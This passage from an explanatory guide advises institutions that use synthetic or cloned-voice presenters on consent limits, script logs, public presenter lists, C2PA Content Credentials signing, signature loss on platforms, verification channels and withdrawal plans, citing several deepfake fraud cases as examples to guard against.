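- what the clone will never do, such as endorse a product, ask for money or telephone anyone
- which employees can generate speech with it, and who must approve each script
- where the institution and its supplier keep the voice samples, and whether the supplier may use them for anything else
- who will report fakes and pay for legal help.

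The limits are useful only if the institution can show that it kept to them, so it should log every approved script and its finished recording. When a strange clip appears, staff can check it against the log within minutes, and the employee doesn't have to prove on her own that she never said the words. The log also makes it harder for a director to disown a recording she approved.

Media companies want files to carry some of this information automatically. *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity* (Priestley, 2026) describes a survey of 127 professionals by SMPTE, a standards body for film and television. The requirements it identified include a way to pass on information about identity and consent throughout production, with the option of removing identifying details for contributors' safety. Until such a system is in general use, organisations have to rely on the signed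 agreement and the log.

### A public list of presenters

The institution should publish a page that lists each synthetic presenter, whether it copies a real person, where it appears and when it started. The page should also state that the institution has not cloned anyone else. Viewers can then check whether an unfamiliar "official" doctor is listed, or whether the institution has cloned a real one.

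The most useful part of the page may be the list of things the presenters never do. "Our doctors never advertise treatments" would expose a fake like Perumal's, and "we never ask for a bank transfer on a call" would expose the Singapore fraud. People can remember and apply such rules without software. The rules only work if the institution makes no exceptions, so a hospital whose fundraising team wants to use the clone in an appeal should decide whether to allow it before publishing the page.

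A list can't expose a perfect copy of an authorised presenter giving plausible advice. For that, people need to check the recording itself.

### How signing works

Most news organisations that sign their recordings use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The resulting provenance metadata goes by the name Content Credentials. Signing and checking a recording takes five steps:

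1. Software calculates a hash of the recording, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters any part of the file.
2. It puts the hash in a manifest, a record that can also list the tools used, the edits and any use of AI.
3. The agency adds a statement of its identity and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the agency holds. The signing software then signs the whole manifest with its own key.
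4. Each signature comes with a certificate containing a matching public key. An independent certificate authority issues the agency's certificate after checking who the agency is.
5. The viewer's software uses the public keys to check the signatures. It then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

An impostor can copy the agency's recording, label and manifest, but if they attach the manifest to a different recording, the hashes won't match. To sign a new recording as the agency, they would need the agency's private key. The same kind of cryptography protects internet banking.

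An impostor could still obtain a certificate in a similar name, so viewers' software needs a list of identities to trust. IPTC keeps one of verified news publishers. France Télévisions is on it and signs its daily news broadcasts. The list is for organisations that publish journalism, so a health agency or law society probably can't join. Such a body can still get a certificate, and should publish the exact name that appears when people check a genuine clip.

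IPTC puts the cost of an identity certificate at hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. Most of the expense comes from connecting the signing software to the institution's production system. A small professional body that makes six videos a year could sign them one at a time.

A valid signature shows who published a recording and whether anyone has changed it since. Like an origin label, it doesn't show whether the contents are true.

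### How signatures get lost

The institution's own website may be the first place a signature disappears. Publishing systems often remove metadata to make files smaller and create several versions of an image for different screens, and each version needs its own signature. Technicians can usually change these settings, but somebody has to check the published file, not just the original.

Social media platforms are harder to control. They commonly compress uploads, so the new file no longer matches the original hash. Even if the platform kept the old manifest, the check would fail unless the platform recorded the change and signed the new version. LinkedIn shows a "cr" symbol on images with valid credentials but strips the metadata from the copy it displays, so a user who saves that copy and runs it through a checking tool finds no credentials. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* acknowledges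 that proving a publisher's authorship elsewhere on the internet needs the platforms' support.

Two techniques can reconnect a stripped file with its manifest if a copy of the manifest is stored online. An invisible watermark hides an identifier in the picture or sound. A fingerprint is calculated from the content itself, so nothing has to be hidden in the file. Both can survive simple changes such as cropping. Sony and Reuters planned to demonstrate a watermark that protects the credentials of news video after the metadata is removed, according to iMagazine's *Sony i Reuters łączą siły przed IBC 2026* (2026). But both techniques sometimes miss a match or find a false one, and a determined impostor may be able to remove a watermark.

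Signatures also fail to reach people for more ordinary reasons. Most viewers don't see Content Credentials unless they install a browser extension. A specification exists for live streams, but as of July 2026 IPTC knew of no broadcaster using it in regular production. 小寺 reports that Japanese broadcasters can't send the data over the air. Someone listening to a kitchen radio couldn't check it anyway. A phone call or a Zoom meeting like the one in Singapore usually has no published file to verify.

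For now, an agency should tell people that a valid signature proves a clip is genuine. It should not tell them that a missing signature proves a clip is fake, because the agency's own clips will often reach them without one.

### A channel for checking

People need a way to ask whether a clip or call is genuine. In April 2022, a fake BBC report blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a railway station that had killed 57 people. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". A denial on an institution's own account mostly reaches its followers, who may not be the people who saw the fake.

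A better channel lets anyone forward a clip and find out whether the organisation made it. A health agency could run it through a messaging app and a telephone number, with staff checking each clip against the log. They should reply "we made this", "we did not make this" or "we are still checking". If staff answer only during office hours, the agency should state this on the page, because fraudsters often press people to act at once.

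People must be able to find the channel without relying on the suspicious message, because an impostor can supply a fake helpline as easily as a fake doctor. A hospital can print its number on appointment letters, and a broadcaster can read its number on air. Anyone who gets an unexpected call should hang up and ring that number. The man in Singapore might have kept his money if he had called the cabinet office before joining the meeting.

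The same team should know how to report fakes to each large platform, including paid advertisements that have no ordinary web address. Before reporting an advertisement, it should save the video, the advertiser's name and the time, because the advertisement may disappear. If a platform offers its tool for finding copies only to prominent accounts, the hospital can try to enrol its own account and ask whether the tool can also cover its doctors.

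### A plan for withdrawal

An institution may have to retire a synthetic presenter because the employee withdraws her consent, a thief gets into the voice software, the supplier goes bankrupt or fakes become so common that the real clips no longer help. It should decide beforehand who can order the withdrawal, including at night and during an emergency. That person then needs to:

1. Stop all scheduled broadcasts and close every account that can generate the voice.
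2. Tell the employee and the checking team what has happened.
3. Mark the presenter as retired on the public list, with the date and time, so that people know to reject anything newer.
4. Ask the supplier to delete the voice samples and the clone, and to confirm this in writing.
5. Decide which old recordings to keep, following the terms of the employee's agreement.
6. If someone may have stolen the private key, have the certificate authority revoke the certificate. Secure timestamps can show which recordings the institution signed before the theft.

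Even after an institution deletes its clone of an employee's voice, impostors can make another from old broadcasts still online. Before she agrees to the cloning, the employee should know that she can end the institution's use of her voice but may never regain full control over it.

An agency also needs a human presenter, already known to the public, who is ready to replace the synthetic one. If someone misuses the synthetic presenter's voice during an outbreak, the agency will have to warn people about the fakes and continue giving health advice on the same day. Audiences may not believe the warning if it comes from someone they don't recognize.
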